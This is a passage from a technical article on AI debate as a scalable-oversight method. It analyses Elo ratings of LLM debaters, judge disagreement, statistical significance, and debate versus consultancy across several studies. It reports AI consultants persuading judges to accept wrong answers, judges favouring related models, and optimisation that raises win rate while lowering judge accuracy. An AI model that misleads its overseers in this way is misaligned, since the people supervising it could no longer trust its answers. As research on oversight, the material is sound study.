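| GPT-4-Turbo (bo32) | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 1.3 (bo1) | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (bo8) | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (bo8) | 2 | 17 |

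All three of Claude 1.3's wins came against versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo (bo8) won only two matches, but it lost the others to the two top-ranked debaters, and its win rates against them were 0.496 and 0.491.

### From win rates to ratings

An Elo rating corrects for the strength of the opposition. The formula behind the separate correct and incorrect ratings also works for aggregate ratings E₁ and E₂, and predicts the first debater's win rate:

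ω̂ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Solving for the ratings turns an observed win rate ω into a gap:

E₁ − E₂ = 400 × log₁₀(ω / (1 − ω))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo (bo4 c8) had a win rate of 0.829 against GPT-3.5-Turbo (bo2). The odds are 0.829/0.171 = 4.85, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.686, so the gap is about 274 points. Two other judges read the same transcripts and produced smaller gaps:

| Judge | Win rate of GPT-4-Turbo (bo4 c8) | Rating gap from this match alone |
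|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.829 | 274 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.757 | 197 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.710 | 156 |

Gaps from single matches rarely fit together exactly. GPT-4-Turbo (bo16) finished about 3 points ahead of bo32 and 3 ahead of bo8, which would make bo32 and bo8 almost equal, but bo32 finished 6 points ahead of bo8 when they met. Khan and colleagues therefore chose the set of ratings that minimises the total squared error over all matches:

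Cost = Σ (ω̂ − ω)²

An optimisation algorithm called BFGS starts from an initial set of ratings and adjusts them until the fit stops improving. The fit uses every margin, so bo32 could rank above bo16 despite losing to it. Their direct match was nearly even, and results against other debaters decided the order.

The formula depends only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction. To get a single set of ratings, Khan and colleagues fixed Claude 2.1 (bo1) at zero, which left 19 ratings to fit to 40 win rates.

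A percentage change in an Elo rating depends on the arbitrary choice of zero point, so only the change in points is meaningful. Reedi and colleagues, who used the same squared-error fit to select debate prompts, describe one family's rise to over 750 points as a 69% increase in performance. That implies a start near 444 and a gain of about 306 points. If they had set the zero point 1,000 points lower, the same gain would have been a 21% increase.

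Khan and colleagues estimated confidence intervals by bootstrapping the ratings over 1,000 random seeds. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new dataset from the original with replacement and refits the ratings to see how much they vary. The researchers don't specify what they resampled, and the choice could change the intervals considerably. Resampling questions would show how far the ratings depend on which questions were in the dataset, while resampling matches would show how far they depend on which debaters faced each other.

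### Other ways to fit the same results

Many evaluators instead fit a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, meaning that they choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this method to rank 20 language models by their answers to instructions. They maximised

Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ × ln(1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)))

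where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times model i beats model j, and βᵢ is the strength of model i. The curve is the same as Elo's on a different scale: one unit of β equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. (Xu and colleagues print the conversion as 400 log₁₀ β, which doesn't match their likelihood, because β there is already a logarithm.)

If one set of ratings reproduces every win rate exactly, both methods give those ratings. Otherwise, they balance the errors differently. Suppose D₁ beats D₂ 60% of the time, D₂ beats D₃ 60% of the time, and D₁ beats D₃ 90% of the time. The first two results predict only 69% for the third. With equal numbers of debates, maximum likelihood puts D₁ 263 points above D₃, while least squares puts it 244 points above.

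The difference arises because the Elo curve flattens towards its ends. At a win rate of 0.9, changing the rating gap barely changes the prediction, so stretching the ratings to fit a lopsided match barely reduces the squared error. Maximum likelihood also makes each debater's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and it gives more weight to matches with more debates. This weighting would have made no difference in this tournament, because every match used 291 questions.

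Khan and colleagues checked their ratings against TrueSkill, a Bayesian system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. For the three judges, the two sets of ratings had correlations between 0.989 and 0.998, and the rankings did not change. The order of the debaters therefore doesn't depend on the squared-error formula. But both systems used the same 40 matches and gave each debater one overall skill rating, so we can't tell from their agreement whether one number is enough to describe a debater's skill.

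### Three judges and three rankings

GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates during the tournament, and its verdicts determined the pairings. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts afterwards. All three judges picked the same winner in 33 of the 40 matches. In each of the other seven, the win rate under at least one judge was within about 0.02 of 0.5.

The judges also agreed about both ends of the ranking. They all had GPT-4-Turbo's bo8, bo16 and bo32 versions in the top three and put the same four versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, in the same order, at the bottom. They disagreed most about the middle:

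| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo judging | Rank with Claude 2.1 judging | Rank with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (bo16) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 2.1 (bo8) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (bo4 c8) | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 (bo4) | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (c16) | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Khan and colleagues suggest that this pattern arose because GPT-4-Turbo had also chosen the drafts, so Claude's best-of-N versions had submitted the arguments that GPT-4-Turbo rated highest. Other judges rated arguments differently. A ranking from a judge that also chose the drafts therefore partly rewards debaters for having arguments selected to suit that judge. Self-preference would not explain the pattern, since Claude 2.1 ranked these three Claude debaters lower than GPT-4-Turbo did.

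The judges' ratings also have different scales, so a 100-point lead with one judge is not equivalent to a 100-point lead with another. The most one-sided result was a win rate of 0.865 with GPT-4-Turbo judging. With GPT-3.5-Turbo judging, the same matchup had a win rate of 0.705, which reduces the rating gap from 323 points to 151.

Khan and colleagues also tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges. In ratings combined across the three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo (bo16) had 141 points, Claude 2.1 (bo4) had 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo (bo16) had −60. The 139-point gap between the lower two predicts that Claude would win 69% of their debates. With human judges, however, those two had very similar results, and both did clearly worse than GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

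The human test was indirect, however, because it compared judge accuracy rather than wins in debates between Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo. One model could win most of those debates even if judge accuracy were equal for both. The test also used only 32 questions. A stronger check would have the two models debate each other before human judges.

### How many questions it takes to separate two debaters

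D₁'s side-swapped win rate is its average score per question, with 1 for a sweep, ½ for a split and 0 for a sweep by D₂. If the debaters are equally good, the expected score is ½, so a split is exactly average and a sweep by either debater is ½ away from it. The variance is therefore

(share of sweeps) × (½)² = (share of sweeps)/4

The standard error of the win rate is the square root of this variance divided by the number of questions. For 291 questions, it depends on the share of sweeps as follows:

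| Share of questions that are sweeps | Standard error of the win rate | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 6 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 14 |
| 100% | 0.029 | 20 |

Fewer sweeps make the estimate more precise but not necessarily more useful. Lopsided questions lead to fewer sweeps because they produce many splits, but they also pull the better debater's win rate towards one half.

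If half the questions are sweeps, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the win rate. GPT-4-Turbo (bo16) had a win rate of 0.505 against bo32, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.55. Confirming such a small lead would take about 20,000 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, nine of the 40 published win rates are within two standard errors of one half, yet the tournament awarded a full point in each of those matches.

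Small datasets make this much worse. Reedi and colleagues used Elo ratings to discard half the prompts in each family at every generation, except in one family where they kept the worst. With ten questions, half of them sweeps, the standard error of the win rate between equal debaters is 0.11, or 78 Elo points. With three questions, it is 0.20, or about 140 points. Averaging over several opponents helps, but every match uses the same few questions, so a prompt that happens to suit them has an advantage in every match.

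### Exact tests on sweeps

An evaluator who only wants to know whether one debater is ahead can ignore the splits and apply an exact binomial test to the sweeps. The test calculates the probability that two equal debaters would, by chance, divide the sweeps at least as unevenly as the observed result.

Suppose D₁ and D₂ debate 291 questions, with 144 splits and 147 sweeps. If D₁ wins 75 of the sweeps and D₂ wins 72, D₁'s win rate is 0.505 and the p-value is about 0.87, so the result is consistent with the debaters being equally strong. If D₁ wins the sweeps by 87 to 60, its win rate is 0.546 and the p-value is about 0.03.

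An evaluator who tests many pairings will find some significant differences by chance. If all 40 matches had been between equally strong debaters, a 5% threshold would produce about two false positives. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues limited the expected share of false positives among the significant results by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows.

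One overall test compared how well the fitted ratings and four equal ratings explained the results. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. This shows that the four debaters were not all equally persuasive to the judge, but it doesn't show that any particular two differ.

### Shared stories and repeated verdicts

These calculations treat each question as separate evidence. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story, so some questions share a text. An error about the plot may make a debater do badly on every question about that story, so five losses could reflect a single error.

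If every story had five questions and the correlation between scores on the same story were 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.021 to 0.028, as if the dataset had only 162 independent questions. To account for this, an evaluator can bootstrap whole stories, so that all the questions about a story are drawn together.

Repeated verdicts on the same question also don't count as separate evidence. When a judge reads both swapped debates in both orders, 291 questions yield 1,164 verdicts. Treating them as independent coin tosses gives a standard error of 0.015. But a judge that pays attention to the arguments will usually reach the same verdict in both orders, so the second reading adds little. If the second reading never changed a verdict, the effective number of verdicts would be 582, and the standard error would be 0.021.

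Dependence between the two debates in a swapped pair can also make the usual standard error too large. If a judge's preferences were as fixed as those of the judge in the moral-dilemma debates, about 76% of swapped pairs would be splits, with each debater winning once, so the average win rate would vary less than if each debate were a coin toss. For evenly matched debaters and 145 questions, the standard error would be 0.020, but treating the 290 debates as independent gives 0.029.

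Averaging all the verdicts on a question into one score before calculating the standard error handles both cases. Results from different pairings are still dependent, because all six pairings in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* debated the same 145 questions. Even so, the overall test's p-value would stay below 0.01 if its test statistic were divided by six, which treats all six pairings on a question as one observation.

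### What a single rating assumes

A single rating assumes that persuasive skill is transitive: if D₁ usually beats D₂ and D₂ usually beats D₃, then D₁ should beat D₃ by more than it beats D₂. Debates could break this rule. Suppose D₁ fills its arguments with loosely relevant quotes, D₂ uses a few careful ones, and D₃ specialises in exposing quotes taken out of context. D₁ might overwhelm D₂ with volume, D₂ might give D₃ nothing to expose, and D₃ might take D₁'s quotes apart:

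| Match | Observed win rate of the first debater | Prediction from the best-fitting ratings |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ against D₂ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D₂ against D₃ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D₃ against D₁ | 0.60 | 0.50 |

No ratings can represent this cycle, because D₁ would have to be rated above D₂, D₂ above D₃, and D₃ above D₁. The best fit gives all three the same rating, so it predicts none of the results correctly.

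A missing match can hide a cycle. If D₃ and D₁ never meet, the ratings fit the other two matches perfectly, with D₁ 70 points above D₂ and D₂ 70 points above D₃. They predict that D₁ would beat D₃ 69% of the time, but it would actually win only 40%. A Swiss tournament leaves many pairs unmatched. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters form 1,140 groups of three, but all three members met one another in only nine. None of those nine groups contains a cycle with any of the three judges, but they are a very small sample.

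Xu and colleagues looked for cycles more thoroughly, although they compared answers to instructions rather than debates. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, its preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the share was 21% to 23%. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both presentation orders, they found no cycles between models. They found a few when they used one random order per comparison.

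Smaller departures from transitivity did occur. As a contestant, the equivalent of a debater here, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Ratings based on those results predict a win rate of 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 0.72.

Swapping sides can itself produce a deviation of this kind. In the logistic model with an answer advantage of b = 2, a skill gap of 1 gives a win rate of 0.61 and a gap of 2 gives 0.74. Chaining two win rates of 0.61 through the Elo formula predicts only 0.71 for the gap of 2, even though skill in this model is transitive.

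Such departures matter most when an evaluator compares every debater with a single reference opponent, which takes only 19 matches for 20 debaters. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. A round robin with Bradley–Terry ratings agreed better with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, than the usual single-reference method did. The rank correlations were 0.854 for the round robin and 0.814 for the single-reference method, or 0.964 and 0.950 after correcting for answer length. A Swiss-style method, which places a new model on a 20-model leaderboard with about five well-chosen matches, did almost as well as the full round robin.

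Cycles can also arise when the judge is perfectly consistent on every question. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and the better debater always sweeps:

| Kind of question | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a quote | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ |
| Drawing an inference | D₂ | D₃ | D₁ |
| Ordering events | D₃ | D₁ | D₂ |

D₁ beats D₂ on two of the three kinds of question, D₂ beats D₃ on two, and D₃ beats D₁ on two. Each has a win rate of 0.67 against the debater it beats. Changing the mix of questions can therefore create a cycle as well as reorder the debaters.

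Finally, the matches must link all the debaters, directly or through shared opponents. After the second round of the tournament, the debaters formed five separate groups, and an evaluator could have added 500 points to everyone in one group without making any prediction worse. Groups also need several links between them, because a single unusual match could otherwise shift a whole group up or down. By the end of the tournament, eight matches had linked the GPT-3.5-Turbo versions to the rest of the field, and six had linked GPT-4-Turbo to Claude. Even in a linked field, a debater that wins every debate has no best finite rating, because raising its rating always improves the fit.

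An evaluator can test these assumptions by leaving out one match at a time, refitting the ratings and predicting the missing win rate. Prediction errors much larger than the standard error would suggest that results depend on particular match-ups. In that case, the evaluator should publish the individual win rates alongside the ranking.

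## Debate against consultancy: whether win rate can compare protocols

An evaluator can't choose between debate and consultancy by running both on unanswered questions and comparing the win rates, because a debater's win rate and a consultant's win rate measure different things. A ranking of debaters avoids this problem by keeping the protocol fixed. The problem does limit Khan and colleagues' broader claim that researchers can use win rates and Elo ratings to optimise oversight protocols without knowing the correct answers.

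### What a consultant's win rate measures

In self-play debate, the side-swapped win rate is always one half. A consultant has no opponent, so its win rate can take any value. Let c be the share of consultancies the consultant wins when it defends the correct answer, and w the share it wins when it defends the incorrect one. If it defends each equally often, then

overall win rate = (c + w)/2

The judge is right when a consultant with the correct answer wins and when a consultant with the incorrect answer loses, so

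judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2 = ½ + (c − w)/2

A consultant that always wins, whether it argues for the correct answer (c = 1) or the wrong one (w = 1), leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, the same as chance. Accuracy depends on the difference between c and w, while the overall win rate is their average, so a win rate of 0.5 is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Higher win rates narrow this range. Because c can't exceed 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 minus the win rate, so if a consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge is right at most 60% of the time.

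Real consultancies show the same problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued in both protocols, citing reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. Each debate had one copy arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. In consultancy, the researchers chose the consultant's side at random, and that side was correct in 218 of 448 sessions.

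Their published breakdown is detailed enough to work out c and w. The last two columns give equal weight to correct and incorrect consultants:

| Judges | Win rate with the correct answer (c) | Win rate with the incorrect answer (w) | Overall win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Sceptical | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 64% |
| All | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 61% |

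The consultants won more often with mainstream judges than with sceptical ones, and the mainstream judges were less accurate. Most of the difference is in w, because mainstream judges believed incorrect consultants much more often.

Debate improved judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Each participant judged several sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than if each had been judged by a different person. The win rates were 0.73 for consultancy and 0.5 for debate, and an evaluator could not tell from them alone which protocol had helped the judges.

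### Making the debaters more persuasive

Researchers can still compare protocols by varying how persuasive the models are within each one and measuring whether judge accuracy rises or falls. If it rises, developers have some reason to expect that training models to win will also help the judge. If it falls, more persuasive models make the protocol worse. This works even though win rates mean different things in different protocols, because each protocol is compared only with itself.

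In the reading debates, judges were more accurate in self-play when the debaters had higher Elo ratings from cross-play. Khan and colleagues also made consultants more persuasive, by choosing the best of several drafts or revising drafts after criticism, but judge accuracy in consultancy fell as the consultants' win rate rose.

In the formula, w rose faster than c. The researchers suggest that chat training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so optimisation could improve the incorrect side more. A consultant that wins nearly every time with the correct answer also has little room to improve.

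The fitted line for consultancy may exaggerate the decline. Khan and colleagues added a point to the fit, 50% accuracy at a win rate of 100%, which the formula guarantees but nobody observed. It pulls down the right-hand end of the line. The consultants' win rate and the judge's accuracy also come from the same verdicts, so a few lucky wins with incorrect answers raise the win rate and lower the accuracy. Lucky wins with correct answers raise both, but there is less room for them if c is already close to 1. The debate result doesn't have this problem, because the ratings and the accuracies came from different questions. However, the line isn't the only evidence of a decline in consultancy, since accuracy also fell as the consultants chose from more drafts.

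With experts that submitted the best of sixteen drafts, the two protocols compared as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy without a transcript | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula, an accuracy of 54% means that the model judge sided with correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with incorrect ones. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points. A model judge that could read the whole story was 92.5% accurate, so debate closed a little over 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing of the story and one that could read it.

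Khan and colleagues also changed the protocols' rules, and win rate would have been a poor guide to those changes. When they extended consultancy to as many as six rounds, judge accuracy went up, although correct and incorrect consultants both won less often. An evaluator who picked the number of rounds with the highest win rate would have picked a shorter consultancy with less accurate judges. In debate, GPT-3.5-Turbo became a much less accurate judge after two rounds while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, a difference that the self-play win rate would not have shown.

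In their experiment with quotes, judges were most accurate when the debaters could submit only quotes from the story, less accurate when they could submit both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when they could submit only arguments. The self-play win rate would not have shown this difference either.

### Where the link was weaker

In these experiments, the judge couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and it mostly didn't help. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat the best of the simpler ways to prompt a single model on only one of ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Claude 2 did no better when it judged debates between GPT-4 debaters than when it answered the questions by itself.

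The rise in accuracy also depended on which model chose the drafts. The link between the debaters' ratings and accuracy was weaker when GPT-4-Base chose them and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The human evidence comes from only three debaters, two of which led to similar accuracy despite a large gap in their ratings.

Kenton and colleagues tested how far the findings carried over to other subjects, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three were "extractive" tasks, in which only the debaters could read the source text. Five were "closed" tasks in subjects such as mathematics and logic, with no hidden text, and one involved images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant, and four models judged. They ran consultancy once for each answer to a question, and randomised which answer came first in the debates.

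Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy across the tasks, although the main text and an appendix disagree about whether the difference was significant for the image questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, since half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether a judge does better after reading a debate than by simply answering the question:

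| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate compared with answering alone | Closed tasks: debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the extractive tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the source text. On the closed tasks, only one judge clearly gained from debate. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the closed tasks, the debaters were copies of it, so their arguments gave it little new information.

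Kenton and colleagues then rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with one draft and with the best of four. They used 512 single-round debates between different debaters, roughly 50 per pair. Their Elo formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead predicts a smaller win rate than it would in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

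On the extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate judgments. On the closed tasks, both the ratings and the accuracies varied little, and there was little sign of a link between them. All the debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with their overall rating, whereas it had in the reading debates.

When Kenton and colleagues let the debater's model choose the best of four drafts, Gemini Pro 1.5's rating seemed to rise, but judge accuracy didn't rise significantly. This weakens the case that persuasiveness itself helps the judge. A better model also understands the source better and makes fewer mistakes, and that may be what helps. Best-of-N changes only which draft the debater submits, so it is closer to a pure test of persuasiveness. Accuracy did rise with best-of-N in the reading debates by Khan and colleagues,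 where the judge's own model chose among up to 32 drafts.

Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. This doesn't conflict with the second-speaker advantage in the moral-dilemma debates. If the debater with the correct answer speaks second in half of the debates, an advantage for speaking last makes the judge more accurate in those debates and less accurate in the others. Average accuracy then stays the same, but a win rate for each speaking position would show the advantage.

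### Debates about mathematics problems

Another group repeated the closed-task experiment with 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, one of the datasets Kenton and colleagues had used. They generated a wrong answer to each problem, with a worked solution supporting it, and ran single-round debates. Seven models debated in a round robin, and four models judged. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate judgments.

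This experiment found no link between persuasiveness and accuracy, while Kenton and colleagues found a modest one when the judge couldn't see the source and almost none when it could. But hiding the source doesn't guarantee a link. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic ran debates on the same kind of stories as Khan and colleagues, with debaters trained by reinforcement learning, and accuracy didn't rise with the debaters' ratings.

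The results probably differ between tasks because a judge that hasn't read the story depends on the debaters for evidence, and a stronger debater finds better quotes. In an arithmetic problem, the judge already has all the information it needs. A more persuasive argument may not help a judge that can't follow the working, and one that can may not need the argument. With only 100 problems, though, each accuracy has a standard error of about four or five points, so a small effect would be hard to see.

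The judges in the mathematics debates also showed signs of self-preference. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, and the Llama2-7B judge sided most often with Llama2-13B, a larger model from the same family. Both GPT judges ranked Llama2-7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Kenton and colleagues had similarly noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than the researchers expected from its abilities.

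Self-preference can hide a link between debaters' ratings and judge accuracy. When a judge favors a debater related to it, the debater's rating in cross-play rises above what the quality of its arguments warrants, but judge accuracy in self-play need not change. The relationship then looks flatter than it is.

### When the model chooses its own answer

In all of these comparisons, the experimenter decides which answer a consultant defends, so it is wrong half the time. A deployed model would usually defend the answer it thinks is right. Suppose it chooses correctly with probability p. Then

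win rate = pc + (1 − p)w

judge accuracy = pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)

When p = ½, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones. A consultant that always wins now leaves the judge with an accuracy of p, which can be high. Greater persuasiveness can also raise accuracy even if the judge gets no better at telling right from wrong. If c and w both rise by one percentage point, accuracy rises by 2p − 1 points, which is zero at p = ½ and about three quarters of a point at p = 0.88.

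Kenton and colleagues studied this case, which they call open consultancy, by keeping only the runs in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given. The model chose correctly on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of image questions. On every type of task, the judge agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate, where an opponent challenges that choice. On extractive tasks, the judge was also more accurate in open consultancy. On the others, the best judge was about as accurate in debate as in consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

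Neither the win rate nor the overall accuracy separates cases where the model chose the wrong answer from cases where it chose the right one. When the model was wrong, judges caught the mistake far more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When it was right, they were slightly more likely to agree with it in open consultancy. A developer who uses verdicts as a training signal may care more about catching mistakes, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

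*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) went further and let both sides choose what to argue. A "proposer" writes a solution and defends it, and a "critic" from the same model decides whether to agree. Both can win or lose. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The debaters did not swap sides, because a proposer attacking its own solution would no longer be giving its honest answer.

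They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The strongest proposer on the programming problems could solve 73.7% of them alone. At that rate, a judge that approved every solution would be 73.7% accurate and the proposer would win every time, but the judge's macro-F1 would be only about 0.42 because it never found a wrong solution.

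Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The next table compares judges who saw only the solution with judges who also saw that statement. The last two columns show how much more often the judge agreed with the proposer, in percentage points:

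| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Change in agreement when the solution was correct | Change in agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +18.5 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +17.7 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +14.0 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −1.6 | +0.9 | +4.5 |

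A proposer's win rate can't show whether a critic helps, because it can fall or rise when the judge's verdicts improve, as the first and third rows show. With Qwen3.5-122B, the critic mainly got the judge to reject wrong solutions, so the proposer won less often. With Opus 4.6, the judge had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the critic's support made the proposer win more often.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and failed for the other two. The researchers note that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

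They also found that the size of debate's advantage depends on the judge. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B barely changed the debate score (0.833 to 0.837) but raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.805, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the lead from 14.0 points to 7.3. A protocol's lead over consultancy, like a debater's win rate, is therefore specific to the judge and its instructions.

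### Accuracy before and after the arguments

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues on scientific and technological claims, judges answered each question before and after reading the arguments, so the researchers could separate what the judges learned from what they already believed. The consultant was the same model as the debaters and defended the true statement in one run and the false one in another. The researchers prepared each debate in both orders.

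Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. These results are weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than they appear. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The percentages are also consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the difference of nearly nine points in final accuracy has a standard error of seven to eight points.

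This result agrees with the other human studies. Debate scored 10 points higher than consultancy in the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, 10 points higher in the COVID-19 experiment and 9 points higher here. The similar sizes may be a coincidence, because the subjects, debaters and judges were very different, but debate was ahead in all three experiments.

Model judges showed no such advantage. Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy had fallen by about six points with debate, also did worse with consultancy, going from 84.4% to 76.6%. The researchers then instructed the judge to hold a correct general belief about the topic in half of the runs and an incorrect one in the other half:

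| General belief given to the judge | Consultancy: accuracy before and after | Debate: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| Incorrect | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

Average accuracy after the arguments was similar, at 48% for consultancy and 51% for debate. But a consultant could change the judge's mind whichever answer it first believed, while a debate slightly strengthened the judge's initial belief. If a judge keeps its original opinion when debaters swap sides, each debater will usually win once, so the win rate can't show whether that opinion is true.

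Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges on the COVID-19 claims. Judges instructed to imitate particular people, including their backgrounds and beliefs, were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 69.8% for a model judge without a persona. Whether debate helps a model judge seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the subject. A developer can't assume that a result with human judges will hold for the model that replaces them.

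### Tuning without an answer key

The claim that win rates can optimise protocols without known answers is true only of the step of making debaters more persuasive. A developer can try different prompts, numbers of drafts or ways of revising drafts, and use the judge's verdicts alone to keep whatever wins more often in cross-play.

Khan and colleagues needed QuALITY's answer key to show that the tuning helps the judge find the truth. The same kind of tuning made judges less accurate in consultancy and had little or no effect on accuracy in debates about mathematics. Win rates went up in every case, so a developer without known answers couldn't have told these outcomes apart.

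Win rate is even less useful for choosing the rules, as the experiments with rounds and quotes show. To choose them, developers need judge accuracy or another measure that requires knowing which answers are correct, such as macro-F1.

An evaluator can sometimes rule a protocol out from verdicts alone, without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose a consultant defends both answers to each question, in separate runs, before the same model judge. If the judge sides with the consultant both times, or against it both times, it has picked each answer once, and exactly one of those verdicts is right. If this happens on 60% of questions, the judge is right half the time on those, so its overall accuracy must be between 30% and 70%. But if the judge picks the same answer both times on every question, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

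A wide spread of Elo ratings also doesn't show that the judge is responding to evidence. A judge that strongly prefers long arguments would separate long-winded debaters from brief ones just as widely. Khan and colleagues did find, however, that stronger judges separated the debaters more widely and were also more accurate.

A developer can instead test the link between win rate and accuracy on questions that have known answers but are otherwise similar to those that don't. They would make the debaters more persuasive in steps, measure accuracy at each step, and use win rate on the questions without known answers only if accuracy had kept rising. The mathematics results suggest that the two sets of questions should be similar in what the judge can see as well as in subject. A developer who tests with stories hidden from the judge learns little about how a judge will do when it can read the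 whole problem but can't follow the solution.

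## Training debaters to win: win rate as a target

Developers can use win rate to improve debaters as well as rank them, by keeping the prompts and training updates that make a debater win more often. Khan and colleagues advise against targeting judge accuracy instead, even though debate is supposed to help the judge find the truth, because a debater arguing for the wrong answer can make the judge more accurate by giving up.

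### How concession changes the two scores

Suppose two copies of a debater argue for opposite answers and the judge is right 75% of the time. A new prompt makes the debater concede in 40% of the debates in which it has the wrong answer. The judge is right in all of those and in 75% of the rest, so judge accuracy rises to

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85

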